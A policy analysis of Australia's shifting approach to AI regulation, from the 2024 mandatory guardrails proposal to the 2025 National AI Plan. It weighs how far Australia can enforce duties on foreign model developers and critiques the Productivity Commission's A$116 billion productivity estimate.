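# Australia's mandatory AI guardrails and its reliance on foreign models

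## What the government proposed in September 2024

Australia regulates artificial intelligence mainly through laws written for other purposes, such as privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination laws, which apply to conduct or harm whatever the technology. The federal government has changed its mind twice about whether these laws are enough. In September 2024 it proposed ten legal duties, called mandatory guardrails, for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. In December 2025 it dropped the guardrails in favour of existing law, and in November 2026 it announced binding rules for the companies behind frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Foreign companies build the most capable models that Australians use, so the dispute has also been about what a country without frontier developers can enforce.

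The Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened a discussion paper for comment from 1 June to 4 August 2023. It received more than 500 submissions and heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and over 200 at roundtables. The Australian Government responded in January 2024 with its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. Submitters broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were insufficient for systems capable of causing harm, but they disagreed about the remedy. Industry groups wanted the government to amend existing laws or issue guidance under them, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new laws, or a dedicated AI Act like those being developed in the European Union and Canada. The government did not decide which legal form to use. It accepted that existing laws probably failed to prevent harms from AI, and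 it promised to consult on mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings while leaving low-risk uses "largely unimpeded".

A temporary group of 12 experts then worked on the detail for seven months, InnovationAus reported in *Australia proposes mandatory guardrails for AI*. Its members included the professors Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024). The result was the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a proposals paper that the industry and science minister, Ed Husic, released on 5 September 2024. The public had four weeks to respond. By 17 October the government had published 275 submissions, according to Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis's *Taking responsibility* (2024).

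### The case for acting before release

The proposal relied on pre-market rules, which are duties a company must meet before it supplies a product, rather than liability after someone is harmed. Australia already has such rules for medicines and medical devices. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources argued that most existing law on AI applies to the business that uses a system, which may not be able to see how another company trained the model inside it. Existing law also tends to apply after the harm has happened. By then, the system's opacity can make it hard for an injured person or a regulator to prove what went wrong, and a fault in a widely used model may already have spread across many sectors.

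The paper also argued that clear rules would help businesses to invest, because low public trust in AI was slowing adoption. It did not estimate the cost of compliance, but it acknowledged that record keeping could be a heavy burden for small and medium-sized firms and asked how to reduce it.

### Two routes into "high-risk"

The department divided responsibility between developers, who design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models and applications, and deployers, who supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. One company can be both, and the department asked how far a deployer could alter a model before counting as a developer. It also distinguished models, such as GPT-4, from the systems built around them, such as the ChatGPT app that runs on GPT-4.

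AI could then count as high-risk because of its use. Where the uses of a system were known or foreseeable, an organisation would assess it against six principles:

- adverse effects on a person's rights under Australian human rights law and Australia's international obligations;
- adverse effects on a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person;
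- adverse effects on groups of people, or on the collective rights of cultural groups;
- adverse effects on the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law;
- the severity and extent of all these effects.

Whether a system counted as high-risk would depend mainly on the severity and extent of its possible harms, since almost any software affects somebody's interests. An organisation would consider how many people a failure could hurt, how likely the failure was, whether it would fall hardest on particular communities, and how well its own precautions worked. In the department's workplace examples, an automated CV scanner that determines whether a candidate suits a job would be high-risk, because it can shut people out of work and discriminate. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be. A rostering system could be high-risk if, for example,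 it took no account of employees' caring duties.

The EU and Canada had written lists of high-risk uses instead. The department worried that a list would sweep in harmless tools that happen to belong to a listed field, and it thought principles would cover new kinds of AI better. But principles give companies less certainty than a list, because a company has to guess how a regulator will read a phrase such as "adverse impacts to the broader Australian economy". The department asked respondents which approach they preferred and whether to ban some uses outright. It proposed to treat defence and national security separately.

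The other route depended on the model itself. The department adapted its definition of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model from Canada's draft law: a model that people can use, or adapt, for a variety of purposes. Nobody can list in advance everything such a model might do, so assessing it by intended use does not work, and by the time a danger becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it. The department therefore concluded that the guardrails should apply to all GPAI models. Canada's draft law also covered them all, while the EU had basic duties for every GPAI model and further duties for those that pose "systemic risk". Because most highly capable models came from abroad, the department also wanted Australian duties to match those in other countries.

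The paper is inconsistent about which GPAI models to cover. It first describes the category as only "advanced, highly-capable" models, then proposes to cover every GPAI model, then invites comment on whether that is right. The definition is broad enough to include small language models that anyone can download, and the department seems unlikely to have wanted a conformity assessment for each of those.

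The department asked whether to narrow the category with a computing-power threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 "FLOPS", or to rely on the principles, a scientific panel or some other indicator. These figures make sense as the total number of floating-point operations, the elementary sums and multiplications of computer arithmetic, that a developer's machines carry out while training a model. The paper's glossary instead defines FLOPS as operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed, but no machine of 2024 came near 10^25 a second. A cluster that sustains 10^19 operations a second reaches a total of 10^25 in about twelve days and 10^26 in just under four months. The EU's AI Act used 10^25, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26. A regulator can apply a training-compute threshold before anyone has tested the model, but compute is only a rough proxy for what the model can do,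 and a fixed threshold catches more models every year as chips improve.

### The ten guardrails

The department said the guardrails serve testing, transparency and accountability, but it did not assign each guardrail to one of the three. The rough grouping below is based on their content and includes the division of labour the department suggested.

| Guardrail | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
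| **Testing** | | |
| 3. Data governance and security | Check the quality and origin of training and test data; store it securely | Do the same for any data it adds |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test before release; monitor and refine afterwards | Watch the running system for new risks |
| **Transparency** | | |
| 6. Informing end-users | Build in ways to label AI-generated content | Tell people when AI makes decisions about them or talks to them; label content |
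| 8. Sharing information along the supply chain | Explain the system's capabilities, limits and risks | Report incidents to the developer |
| **Accountability** | | |
| 1. Accountability process | Publish governance policies, roles and a compliance strategy | Publish who oversees the system in use |
| 2. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks, including those inherent in a GPAI model | Follow instructions; manage the risks of its own use |
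| 5. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand it and intervene | Train the people who oversee it |
| 7. Challenge and complaint | No separate duty | Give affected people a way to complain |
| 9. Records | Keep technical documentation on data, design and testing | Keep records of deployment and use |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Assess compliance before deployment | Reassess if retraining or other changes affect compliance |

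Most of this would be familiar to a bank or hospital that already manages risk. The newer and heavier requirements applied to companies that make models.

Under guardrail 4, GPAI developers would have to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour, including unplanned abilities that emerged in training. Developers would also have to evaluate the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour), its training data and its architecture. The proposal is much less clear about what they would have to do after a bad result. The department wanted "specific, objective and measurable" performance metrics but let the choice of metrics depend on the system, and it named no dangerous capability that would by itself bar a release. Guardrail 2 comes closest, suggesting that a severe enough risk might lead a company to reconsider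 deployment.

Guardrail 8 would require developers to tell deployers about their data sources, the main design decisions that affect performance, and the system's capabilities, limitations and risks, with allowance for trade secrets. How much a deployer can do with this information depends on how it gets the model. A developer that runs the model on its own machines and sells access through a programming interface keeps control of it. A deployer can change an open-source model, however, and the department had not settled who should then carry which duty. Deployers would also report incidents to developers. The guardrails did not expressly require anyone to report serious incidents to the Australian Government, although the department noted that the EU required makers of GPAI models with systemic risk to report them.

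Guardrail 9 would require developers to keep records of design specifications, test methods and results, datasets, known limitations and risk measures, and to give them to the authorities on request. Anyone training a large state-of-the-art GPAI model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities would also have to disclose the training run to the government. This idea came from the US executive order and is based on the view that the scale of computing gives early warning of risk. The department gave no deadline for the disclosure and no figure for "large".

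Guardrail 10, conformity assessment, would require an organisation to check a high-risk system against the other guardrails and obtain a certificate before placing it on the market, then repeat the assessment periodically. The developer, a third party or a government body could do the check. The strictness of the requirement would depend almost entirely on who assessed the system, but the department left that open, partly because Australia might not have enough qualified assessors at first. According to the Australian Government, some submissions to the 2023 consultation had already warned that companies assessing themselves would underestimate their risks.

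### Three ways to make them law

The guardrails needed a statute behind them, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out three possibilities.

Under the domain-specific option, each agency would review its own laws and add any missing guardrails. Existing regulators would enforce the guardrails with their current powers. Businesses already know these regulators, and a company in a single sector would avoid a second layer of rules. But pre-market duties would be possible only where the law already allowed for them, as it does for therapeutic goods, and a regulator short of money or technical staff might do nothing about AI. A company working across several sectors could face a different version of the guardrails in each.

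Some existing sector law was already preventive, as the department's own case study shows. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, had registered an enforceable code for search engines that took effect in March 2024. It covers AI features and requires steps to keep AI-generated child sexual abuse and terrorist material out of results. A further standard, due in December 2024, put duties on high-risk generative AI services and on platforms that distribute open-source models. These duties cover only the illegal and restricted content that the Act was written for, so the example supports the department's complaint about gaps as much as it counters it.

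A framework Act would put the definitions, the high-risk threshold and the guardrails in one place. Its provisions would have no effect until Parliament or an agency amended another law to refer to them, and that law's regulator would then enforce them with its existing penalties. This would make the definitions consistent but leave the limits on regulators' powers unchanged, so pre-market rules would still depend on the scope of each sector law, and duties might never apply to the companies that develop models.

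The last option was an Australian AI Act with its own enforceable duties and an independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. Parliament could write pre-market duties for developers directly into the Act. To avoid duplication, a sector law would take precedence wherever it met or exceeded the Act's standard; Canada's draft AI law, for example, left medical devices to the law that already governed them. The drawbacks were the time and money needed to set up a regulator, and the risk of overlapping duties if the Act was poorly drafted.

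The department did not name a preferred option, but its analysis leaned towards the AI Act. It had based its case for guardrails on the need to prevent harm and to reach developers, and it said only the AI Act could do both across the economy. It also conceded that the domain-specific option of amending existing laws might need parts of the other two options to deliver pre-market rules in full. Someone who thought prevention mattered less, or that sector regulators understood their industries better than a new body would, could accept the whole comparison and still choose to amend existing laws.

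### The voluntary standard

On the same day, the government issued the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) so that organisations could start on the practices before any law was in place. It also has ten guardrails. According to the department's *Introduction to the standard*, the first nine closely follow the mandatory proposals, but the tenth covers engagement with the people affected by an organisation's systems instead of conformity assessment. The standard creates no legal duties, according to *The 10 guardrails*, also from the department.

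The standard was also written mainly for deployers, who make up most of the Australian businesses using AI and had told the department they most needed help. More complex guidance for developers was left to the next version. In the meantime, the standard was meant to influence developers through procurement. It advised deployers to ask their suppliers about identified risks and potential harms, and to write the agreed processes into the contract. That works for a customer with bargaining power, but much less well for a small firm that buys access to a large foreign model on standard terms. On 21 October 2025 the department followed the standard with a simpler document, the *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which reduced the ten guardrails to six "essential practices".

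## Whether Australia could enforce rules on models built abroad

When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed aligning Australia's rules with other countries', it noted that most highly capable models "are not currently developed domestically". Alignment makes rules cheaper to follow, but Australia would still have to decide what to do about a developer that ignored them. Alignment also depends on other countries keeping their rules. By the end of January 2025, Canada's bill had lapsed and President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order, leaving only the EU's AI Act among the foreign rules the department had drawn on.

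To enforce a duty on a foreign developer, Australia would need a law that covers the developer and a way to make it comply. The department dealt mainly with the law, saying that only an AI Act would clearly cover developers because the other two options build on Acts that mostly bind businesses using AI. In comparing the options, it did not discuss how a regulator would inspect a developer with no Australian office or collect a penalty from it.

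### A recruiter using an American model

Suppose an Australian recruitment agency sends CVs to a language model on an American company's servers, and the model sorts the applicants into suitable and unsuitable. Going by the department's examples, this is a high-risk use. The model would also be high-risk in itself because it is a general-purpose model, so both companies would have duties.

| Guardrail | What the recruiter can do | What only the developer can do |
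|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Name the staff who answer for the screening | Publish its policies for the model |
| 2. Risk management | Stop the model from rejecting anyone on its own | Reduce biases inside the model |
| 3. Data governance | Protect the CVs; check its own selection criteria | Trace and check the training data |
| 4. Testing | Compare results for CVs that differ only in name, sex or age | Test before release; examine weights and training data |
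| 5. Human oversight | Train staff to overrule the model | Design outputs that staff can interpret |
| 6. Informing people | Tell applicants that AI is assessing them | Build in ways to label generated content |
| 7. Complaints | Have a person reread a rejected CV | No separate duty |
| 8. Sharing information | Report failures to the developer | Disclose data sources, limits and known risks |
| 9. Records | Keep the CVs, results and final decisions | Keep records of design, training and tests |
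| 10. Conformity assessment | Assess its own use of the model | Assess the model itself |

An Australian regulator could compel the recruiter to do everything in the middle column, because the recruiter has staff and money in the country. It could also order the recruiter to stop the screening altogether. These powers would achieve much for this use, because the recruiter can detect discrimination without knowing anything about the training data. If it submits a thousand pairs of CVs that are identical except for a man's or a woman's name, and the model passes noticeably fewer of the women, it has found discrimination. The result holds only for the version tested, so the recruiter has to test again if the developer changes the model on its servers.

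The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), whose members include multinational software companies, made a similar argument against disclosing training data in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024). It argued that knowing what went into a model does not tell a deployer whether it will perform well at a particular task, and that testing the outputs gives a better indication. This is persuasive for CV screening, but much less so for a danger outside the recruiter's own use, such as a model's ability to help someone build a weapon, because the recruiter has no reason to test for that and could not fix it.

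To enforce the right-hand column, the regulator has to be able to act against the developer. A developer with an Australian subsidiary has money and business in Australia that it could lose, although the subsidiary may not hold the weights or the test records. If the developer has no Australian subsidiary, an Australian court could impose a penalty that nobody can collect, because courts generally do not enforce another country's penalties.

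The regulator could still put indirect pressure on foreign developers. If guardrail 10 prevented Australian deployers from using a model without the developer's documents, the developer would have to supply them or lose its Australian customers. A small recruiter could never negotiate this alone, but under a mandatory rule every Australian customer would ask for the same documents.

The recruiter might also be a developer itself. The department's definition includes anyone who combines AI models and applications, which could include a recruiter that connects the model to its database of applicants. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer takes on a developer's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or offers it under its own name. The AIIA complained that the Australian definitions overlapped, because "deployer" was broad enough to include end-users and a deployer whose outputs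 helped to train a model might also count as a developer.

### The same recruiter with a downloaded model

If the recruiter downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and runs it on its own computers, it gains a good deal of control. It can keep one version for as long as it likes, test it without limit, retrain it on its own past decisions and log everything. It could also examine the weights, though few recruiters would learn much from them. It still cannot reconstruct the training data or the developer's safety tests unless the developer has published them.

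The recruiter controls this copy of the model, so the original developer cannot monitor it or switch it off. If the developer corrects a fault, the recruiter has to install the new version. Guardrail 4's duty to monitor and refine a model after release, and much of the incident reporting under guardrail 8, would therefore have little effect here.

Enforcement against the developer becomes harder too. A company that gives its model away may have no Australian customers to lose, and once people have copied the weights, blocking the original download does not remove the copies. The regulator can then pursue only the recruiter, any Australian company that hosts the model, and the websites that distribute it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had not settled how to divide duties for open-source models, and it also asked how to stop companies from calling a model open merely to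 escape regulation.

### What the submissions said about foreign developers

Swan (2024) reported that the minister, Ed Husic, described overwhelming support for action but disagreement about what form it should take. The submissions are good evidence of what organisations wanted, but they don't reliably indicate how developers would behave.

The consumer group CHOICE asked for the most. Its *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) called for an AI Act, high-risk status for all general-purpose AI, and an AI Commissioner with civil and criminal penalty powers. CHOICE cited its own survey of 1,058 households, in which 78% agreed that businesses should have to ensure an AI system is fair and safe before release. It did not say how the commissioner would use these powers against a company overseas.

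The business groups also did not address whether Australia could enforce rules on models built abroad. The AIIA rejected an AI Act and wanted a narrow framework, with the detail left to standards. The employers' association Ai Group preferred a blend of the domain-specific and framework options. Its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024) was chiefly concerned with costs for small firms and the confidentiality of test data. It also objected that continuous monitoring would tie a supplier and its customer together for longer than a sale usually warrants. The Tech Council of Australia, another industry body, told members in its *TCA Summary* that it favoured using established regulators, and that questions remained about enforcement against organisations that use AI models in high-risk settings.

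The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), also preferred a framework law. It warned in its *DISR proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI* that a new AI regulator could create duplication and confusion. A framework law would avoid the duplication, but it is one of the two options that the department thought might not reach developers.

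The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, whose co-director Edward Santow sat on the government's expert group, gave enforcement more attention in its submission on the guardrails (2024). It accepted either a framework Act or an AI Act, if carefully drafted, and wanted a regulator to oversee the rules. It also wanted a "piggy-back" provision, modelled on Victoria's human rights charter, so that people who already have a legal claim, such as a rejected job applicant suing for discrimination, could also rely on a breach of the guardrails. The institute also proposed presuming that whoever is responsible for a decision made using AI is legally liable for its impact, unless they can show otherwise. The applicant would then have somebody in Australia to sue, but in the CV example that would be the recruiter, not the foreign developer.

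The Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance, a union for journalists and performers, complained that generative AI was already being used to steal work. Only a model's developer can fully answer that complaint, because only the developer knows what data it trained the model on.

Industry's warnings about Australia's small market included the AIIA's view that complex rules could deter innovative AI companies from entering. InnovationAus' *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act* reported that the Tech Council had warned of an "exodus" of AI capability and investment if the government introduced technology-specific rules and tightened copyright. But Australia could lose investment without losing access to models, since an American developer that builds nothing in Australia could still sell to every recruiter there.

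Technology companies sometimes withhold products because of regulation. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week to protest a law that would make platforms pay publishers, and restored it after the government agreed to amendments. Google had threatened to withdraw its search engine over the same law, but stayed and made deals with publishers. In July 2024 Meta said it would hold back a new model from the EU, a far larger market, because of regulatory uncertainty. A developer's threat to leave Australia is therefore credible, though how credible seems to depend on what the rule would cost the developer. If Australia asked only for tests and documents that a developer already prepares for the EU, leaving would save the developer very little.

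That reply raises another objection, that Australia may not need its own rule at all. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent advisory body on economic reform, took this view in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024). It described Australia as often an "international regulation-taker" on AI, advised against extra local rules without a demonstrated Australian need, and noted that foreign regulation may already be built into imported models. The AIIA similarly wanted Australian conformity assessments to match foreign ones, though it considered the EU's Act too prescriptive to copy.

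The commission is right about protections built into a model's weights. If EU law leads a developer to train a model to refuse requests for weapons designs, Australians who use the same model get the same refusals. But a company can also offer protections country by country. CHOICE cited press reports that Europeans could opt out of having Meta's AI trained on their photos and posts while Australians could not. Foreign law did not protect Australians in that case, so a local rule would not have duplicated it. Australia could probably best avoid duplication by accepting foreign test results and certificates while keeping its own power to demand them.

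In *Mandatory Guardrails*, Good Ancestors, an Australian AI safety policy organisation, supported meaningful duties for frontier developers and argued that Australia should be "courageous" and make its domestic rules shape global behaviour. It also warned that a single set of guardrails for every model and company would regulate some too heavily or others too lightly, or both. Its summary does not explain how Australia would get a foreign laboratory to change what it does worldwide.

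Access to Australian customers gives the government some leverage, but probably not enough to make a developer cancel a model that it can sell everywhere else. A developer might, however, hand over a safety report to keep its Australian sales. In a later submission to the Department of Home Affairs, Good Ancestors asked for similar disclosure, with frontier developers required to publish their safety frameworks and test results. The Australian AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November 2025 to test models, could then check a developer's specific claims.

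If Australia cannot reach developers, the duties fall on deployers, which is the weakest part of relying on local enforcement. Good Ancestors' *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* argued that developers should bear the risk of harm from their systems, because the Australian businesses that deploy them often lack the tools to manage it. The Productivity Commission, which was far less keen on new regulation, also observed that users have little control over a model's quality, but added that they strongly influence where it is deployed and with what safeguards. It is reasonable to hold the recruiter responsible for letting a model reject people and for failing to run a simple test on paired CVs, but much harder to justify holding it responsible for a fault that no reasonable test would have found. The Human Technology Institute partly met this concern by asking only for "reasonable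 steps" to comply and by suggesting reduced liability for organisations that show good-faith compliance.

### Australia's record against foreign technology companies

Australia's online safety law is the closest evidence of what enforcement might achieve. Industry bodies draft codes under the Online Safety Act, and the eSafety Commissioner can register a code or, if it falls short, write a binding standard instead. The search engine code applies to services for end-users in Australia, so whether it covers a company depends on where the company's users are. eSafety registered the code only after asking for changes to cover generative AI, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The standard that followed requires risk assessments, user reporting and efforts to filter illegal material out of prompts and outputs.

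Microsoft, Meta and Stability AI criticised the draft standards in February 2024. They argued that strict rules could make AI worse at detecting harmful material, according to The Guardian's *Tech Firms Criticize New Australian Standards for Generative AI in Online Safety* (2024). eSafety still registered the standard that June, and it took effect in December.

In 2025 eSafety used the standard against a UK-based company whose "nudify" services turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. After a formal warning, the company blocked Australian users. eSafety also announced that Hugging Face, a foreign website that distributes open-weight models, had changed its terms to require people who upload models to reduce the risk that the models will be used to make child abuse or pro-terror material. The change is encouraging for the regulation of downloaded models because it shows that a regulator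 can get results from the distributor when it has little power over the developer. But the material involved is illegal in many countries and Hugging Face had little reason to defend it, whereas a frontier developer would have far more to lose from a rule that delayed its main product.

eSafety had less success when it tried to control what people outside Australia could see. In April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney, and eSafety ordered X Corp, the owner of the social network X, to remove 65 posts containing the video. X blocked them for users in Australia. Australians could still see them through a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country, so eSafety asked the Federal Court to make X hide the posts worldwide. The court granted a temporary order, but in May Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend it. He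 held that the Act required only reasonable steps, and that hiding the posts from everyone in the world went beyond that. He also noted that an American court would be unlikely to enforce such an order. eSafety dropped the case in June.

The judgment depended on the wording of one Act, so Parliament could still write a wider duty for AI developers, but the difficulty with foreign courts would remain. Blocking Australian users also works less well against a dangerous model than against a violent video. It would protect the applicants in the CV example, whose harm comes from use in Australia, but it would not stop someone in another country from using the same model to attack an Australian hospital's computers.

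Another dispute with X is more relevant to the guardrails on records and disclosure. In 2023 eSafety fined X A$610,500 for not properly answering a notice about how it handled child sexual exploitation material. X argued that the notice had gone to Twitter Inc, which no longer existed after a merger. The Federal Court rejected this in October 2024, and X lost its appeal in 2025. An Australian regulator can therefore require an American company to answer questions about its internal practices, but it is harder to check the answers when the staff and records are in California.

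The ban on social media accounts for children under 16 has tested compliance on a larger scale. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Ten large services, including Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, said they would comply, and none left the country. Reddit applied the law while challenging it in the High Court. In January 2026 the government said platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure doesn't show how many children stayed on with a false age or opened a new account.

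This is fairly strong evidence that large foreign companies will accept a costly Australian rule when they have millions of users and advertising revenue in the country. It supports the case for duties on hosted AI services, such as labelling content or blocking particular uses. It is weaker evidence for rules that require developers to test models before release. eSafety can open a trial account from Sydney to see whether a platform checks ages, but no regulator can use one to find out what a developer discovered while training a model, or whether it left a bad result out of its report.

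## The Productivity Commission's estimates and the December 2025 decision

By mid-2025 the government had neither legislated the guardrails nor dropped them. In December 2024 the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had asked the Productivity Commission to propose reforms that would lift Australia's productivity growth, which in the decade to 2020 was the slowest in 60 years. The commission gave its proposals on AI in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), an interim report published on 5 August.

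The commission wanted each regulator to begin with a "gap analysis" of the laws it administers. The regulator would ask how people use AI in its field, how much AI adds to existing risks, and whether current law covers the added risk. If it does not, the government should enforce or amend that law, and if that fails, write a new technology-neutral one. In 2024, for example, Parliament banned sharing sexual images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. Rules specific to AI would be a last resort, and the commission recommended pausing the guardrails until the reviews were complete.

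The Productivity Commission was most concerned about duplication. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, had found that its existing rules contained close parallels to all ten guardrails, so a maker of AI-based devices might have to prove the same things twice. The commission also objected to treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default, because the guardrails could then apply to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok even if existing law dealt well with their uses.

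The medical example is a good one, but few other products have such thorough pre-market rules. The law on medical devices is also easier to review because they have a regulator, while general-purpose models have none. The commission did not say which agency should check whether Australian law deals with a chatbot that can help someone make a weapon.

### From 2.3% to A$116 billion

The commission estimated that AI would probably raise multifactor productivity by more than 2.3% over ten years. Multifactor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Other studies had estimated gains from 0.5% to 13%. The commission started from one of the lowest estimates, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, and changed two of its assumptions.

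| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Labour saved on an affected task | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| Productivity gain in affected activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain across the whole economy | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The last row is the share of activity affected multiplied by the gain in that activity.

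Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of computer vision that estimated how often a firm would save money by building its own system at 2022 prices. The Productivity Commission replied that computing costs were falling fast and that firms would not each have to build their own system. It assumed that adoption would be split evenly between custom systems, which would pay for themselves on 50% of tasks, and ready-made systems, which would do so on 90%, giving an average of 70%.

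The commission's other change was to count savings in capital. Acemoglu assumed that AI saves only labour, so he multiplied the 21.5% by labour's share of income, about 53%, to get 11.4%. The commission thought AI often saves capital too, because a programmer who works faster also gets more out of a laptop and an office. It assumed this was true of half of all uses, so it averaged 11.4% and 21.5% to get 16.4%.

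The commission converted the 2.3% into a gain in labour productivity, or output per unit of labour, by dividing it by labour's share of income, 0.53. The result, about 4.3%, assumes that businesses respond to higher productivity by investing more, so that capital grows in line with output. A gain of that size is worth A$116 billion, or A$4,300 a person, based on Australia's 2023–24 GDP of A$2.67 trillion.

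The A$116 billion is 4.3% of a single year's GDP, so it is how much higher *annual* output would be at the end of the decade. The phrase "over the next decade" makes it sound like a ten-year total, which would be around A$640 billion if the gain built up evenly.

Most of the difference from Acemoglu's estimate comes from the adoption rate. With his 23% and the commission's other assumptions, the gain would be about 0.75%, or A$38 billion a year. The even split between custom and ready-made systems is a judgement, and the only Australian data in the calculation are GDP, population and labour's share of income. The 21.5% figure is probably too low, because it is based on experiments with early language models and today's models are far more capable. The commission called its estimate conservative and very uncertain, which seems fair.

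### What the figure leaves out

None of these steps involves regulation. The Productivity Commission said in an appendix that it could not estimate the effects of its AI reforms directly, and it did not estimate the cost of the guardrails either. The A$116 billion is the projected gain from AI as a whole. How much of it the guardrails put at risk depends on how far they would slow adoption, which the commission did not estimate. If they cost Australia 1% of the gain, the loss would be about A$1.2 billion a year by the end of the decade; if they cost 10%, it would be nearly A$12 billion.

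The publicity made that distinction easy to miss. When the Productivity Commission released the report, it put the A$116 billion figure next to a warning from Commissioner Stephen King that economy-wide AI rules could limit "a potentially enormous growth opportunity".

The commission cited studies of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, as evidence that regulation slows investment. They found that venture investment in European technology fell by 24% relative to the United States and that the number of new apps entering the market halved. The comparison is loose because the GDPR restricts the use of personal data, while the guardrails mostly require tests, records and disclosure. The commission also quoted Australian businesses. The AIIA reported a "wait-and-see" effect on investment, and the accounting software company MYOB wanted to know the status and timing of the guardrails. These are largely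 complaints about uncertainty, which the government could have resolved by either passing or dropping the guardrails. The commission conceded that it could not tell how much the uncertainty had reduced investment.

The commission observed that Australia imports much of its AI and repeated its view that Australia should be a "regulation taker". Its estimate relies on imports because it includes ready-made systems such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, which, the commission noted, a small set of big firms develop and license to others. If the 50% rate for custom systems applied to all adoption, the gain would fall from 2.3% to 1.6%. Losing access to foreign models would therefore cause a large economic loss, but the commission did not say how likely the guardrails were to drive developers away.

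### The Human Technology Institute's reply

The Human Technology Institute, which had supported legislation in 2024, responded on 15 September. Its *Submission to the Productivity Commission* (Davis, Sacher and Santow, 2025) objected that the commission had estimated the monetary value of AI's benefits but not the cost of its harms. Australians lost more than A$2 billion to scams in 2024, and the submission cited a report attributing a rise of over 25% in early 2025 to AI. From these figures, it suggested an extra cost of around A$500 million a year. It also pointed to Robodebt, a government scheme that used a crude algorithm to issue unlawful welfare debts. The government had expected the scheme to save A$1.7 billion, but paid A$2.4 billion to the people affected.

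These sums are small beside A$116 billion a year, and attributing the whole rise in scams to AI probably overstates its role. But judging the guardrails requires comparing how much harm they would prevent with how much they would reduce growth, and neither side had estimated either. Davis and colleagues asked for independent modelling of the harms and a cost-benefit analysis of three options: a permissive approach, a prescriptive one like the EU's, and the one they preferred, a flexible framework law alongside changes to existing Acts.

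They also doubted the productivity gains, citing a Danish study of 25,000 workers that found chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. The study is weaker evidence than it looks, because workers can produce more in the same hours for the same pay, and because it covers older models.

Their point about timing is more persuasive. They called a review of the whole of Australian law "Herculean" and unnecessary, and proposed a quick review of the greatest risks while work on the guardrails continued. They argued that waiting would leave the government to legislate hastily after an emergency, as it had with cybersecurity and online safety. An incident did bring mandatory rules back the following year.

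### Changes abroad and a new minister

Canada's bill and President Biden's executive order were both gone by the end of January 2025, leaving the EU's AI Act as the only foreign model for the guardrails. On 23 July, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan. According to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, the plan treats AI as an international contest, in which the United States must lead on standards to secure economic and military benefits.

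In August the Productivity Commission could cite only press reports that the EU might pause parts of its AI Act. On 19 November the European Commission formally proposed delaying duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. But the EU's duties for general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025, and California had passed a law in September requiring frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. Foreign governments were therefore retreating more from rules on high-risk uses than from rules on the largest models, although the Australian proposal had combined the two.

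The guardrails proposal had also lost the minister who launched it. After Labor won the May 2025 election, Ed Husic lost his cabinet post in a contest between party factions, and Tim Ayres took over industry and science. Husic's removal had no obvious connection to AI, and he continued to argue for an AI Act from the backbench.

### The National AI Plan

The government published the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) on 2 December. Its goals are to capture the opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. The department's list of Australia's strengths includes A$10 billion of data centre investment in 2024 and the world's third-highest use of Claude, an American model, after adjusting for population.

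The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out the regulatory decision in the safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*. Existing laws remain "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and each agency and regulator stays responsible for harms in its own field. The chapter does not mention the mandatory guardrails or the government's decision to drop them. MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025) reported the same day that there would be no separate AI legislation.

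The department promised targeted changes where gaps appeared. It was considering further restrictions on "nudify" apps and reforms to tackle algorithmic bias, and the attorney-general was working on a new version of the Privacy Act. A Treasury review had found that consumer law protects buyers of AI products as well as it protects other buyers, though some minor points needed clarifying. One was who counts as the "manufacturer" when several companies contribute to an AI system, which matters a great deal if the company that trained the model is overseas.

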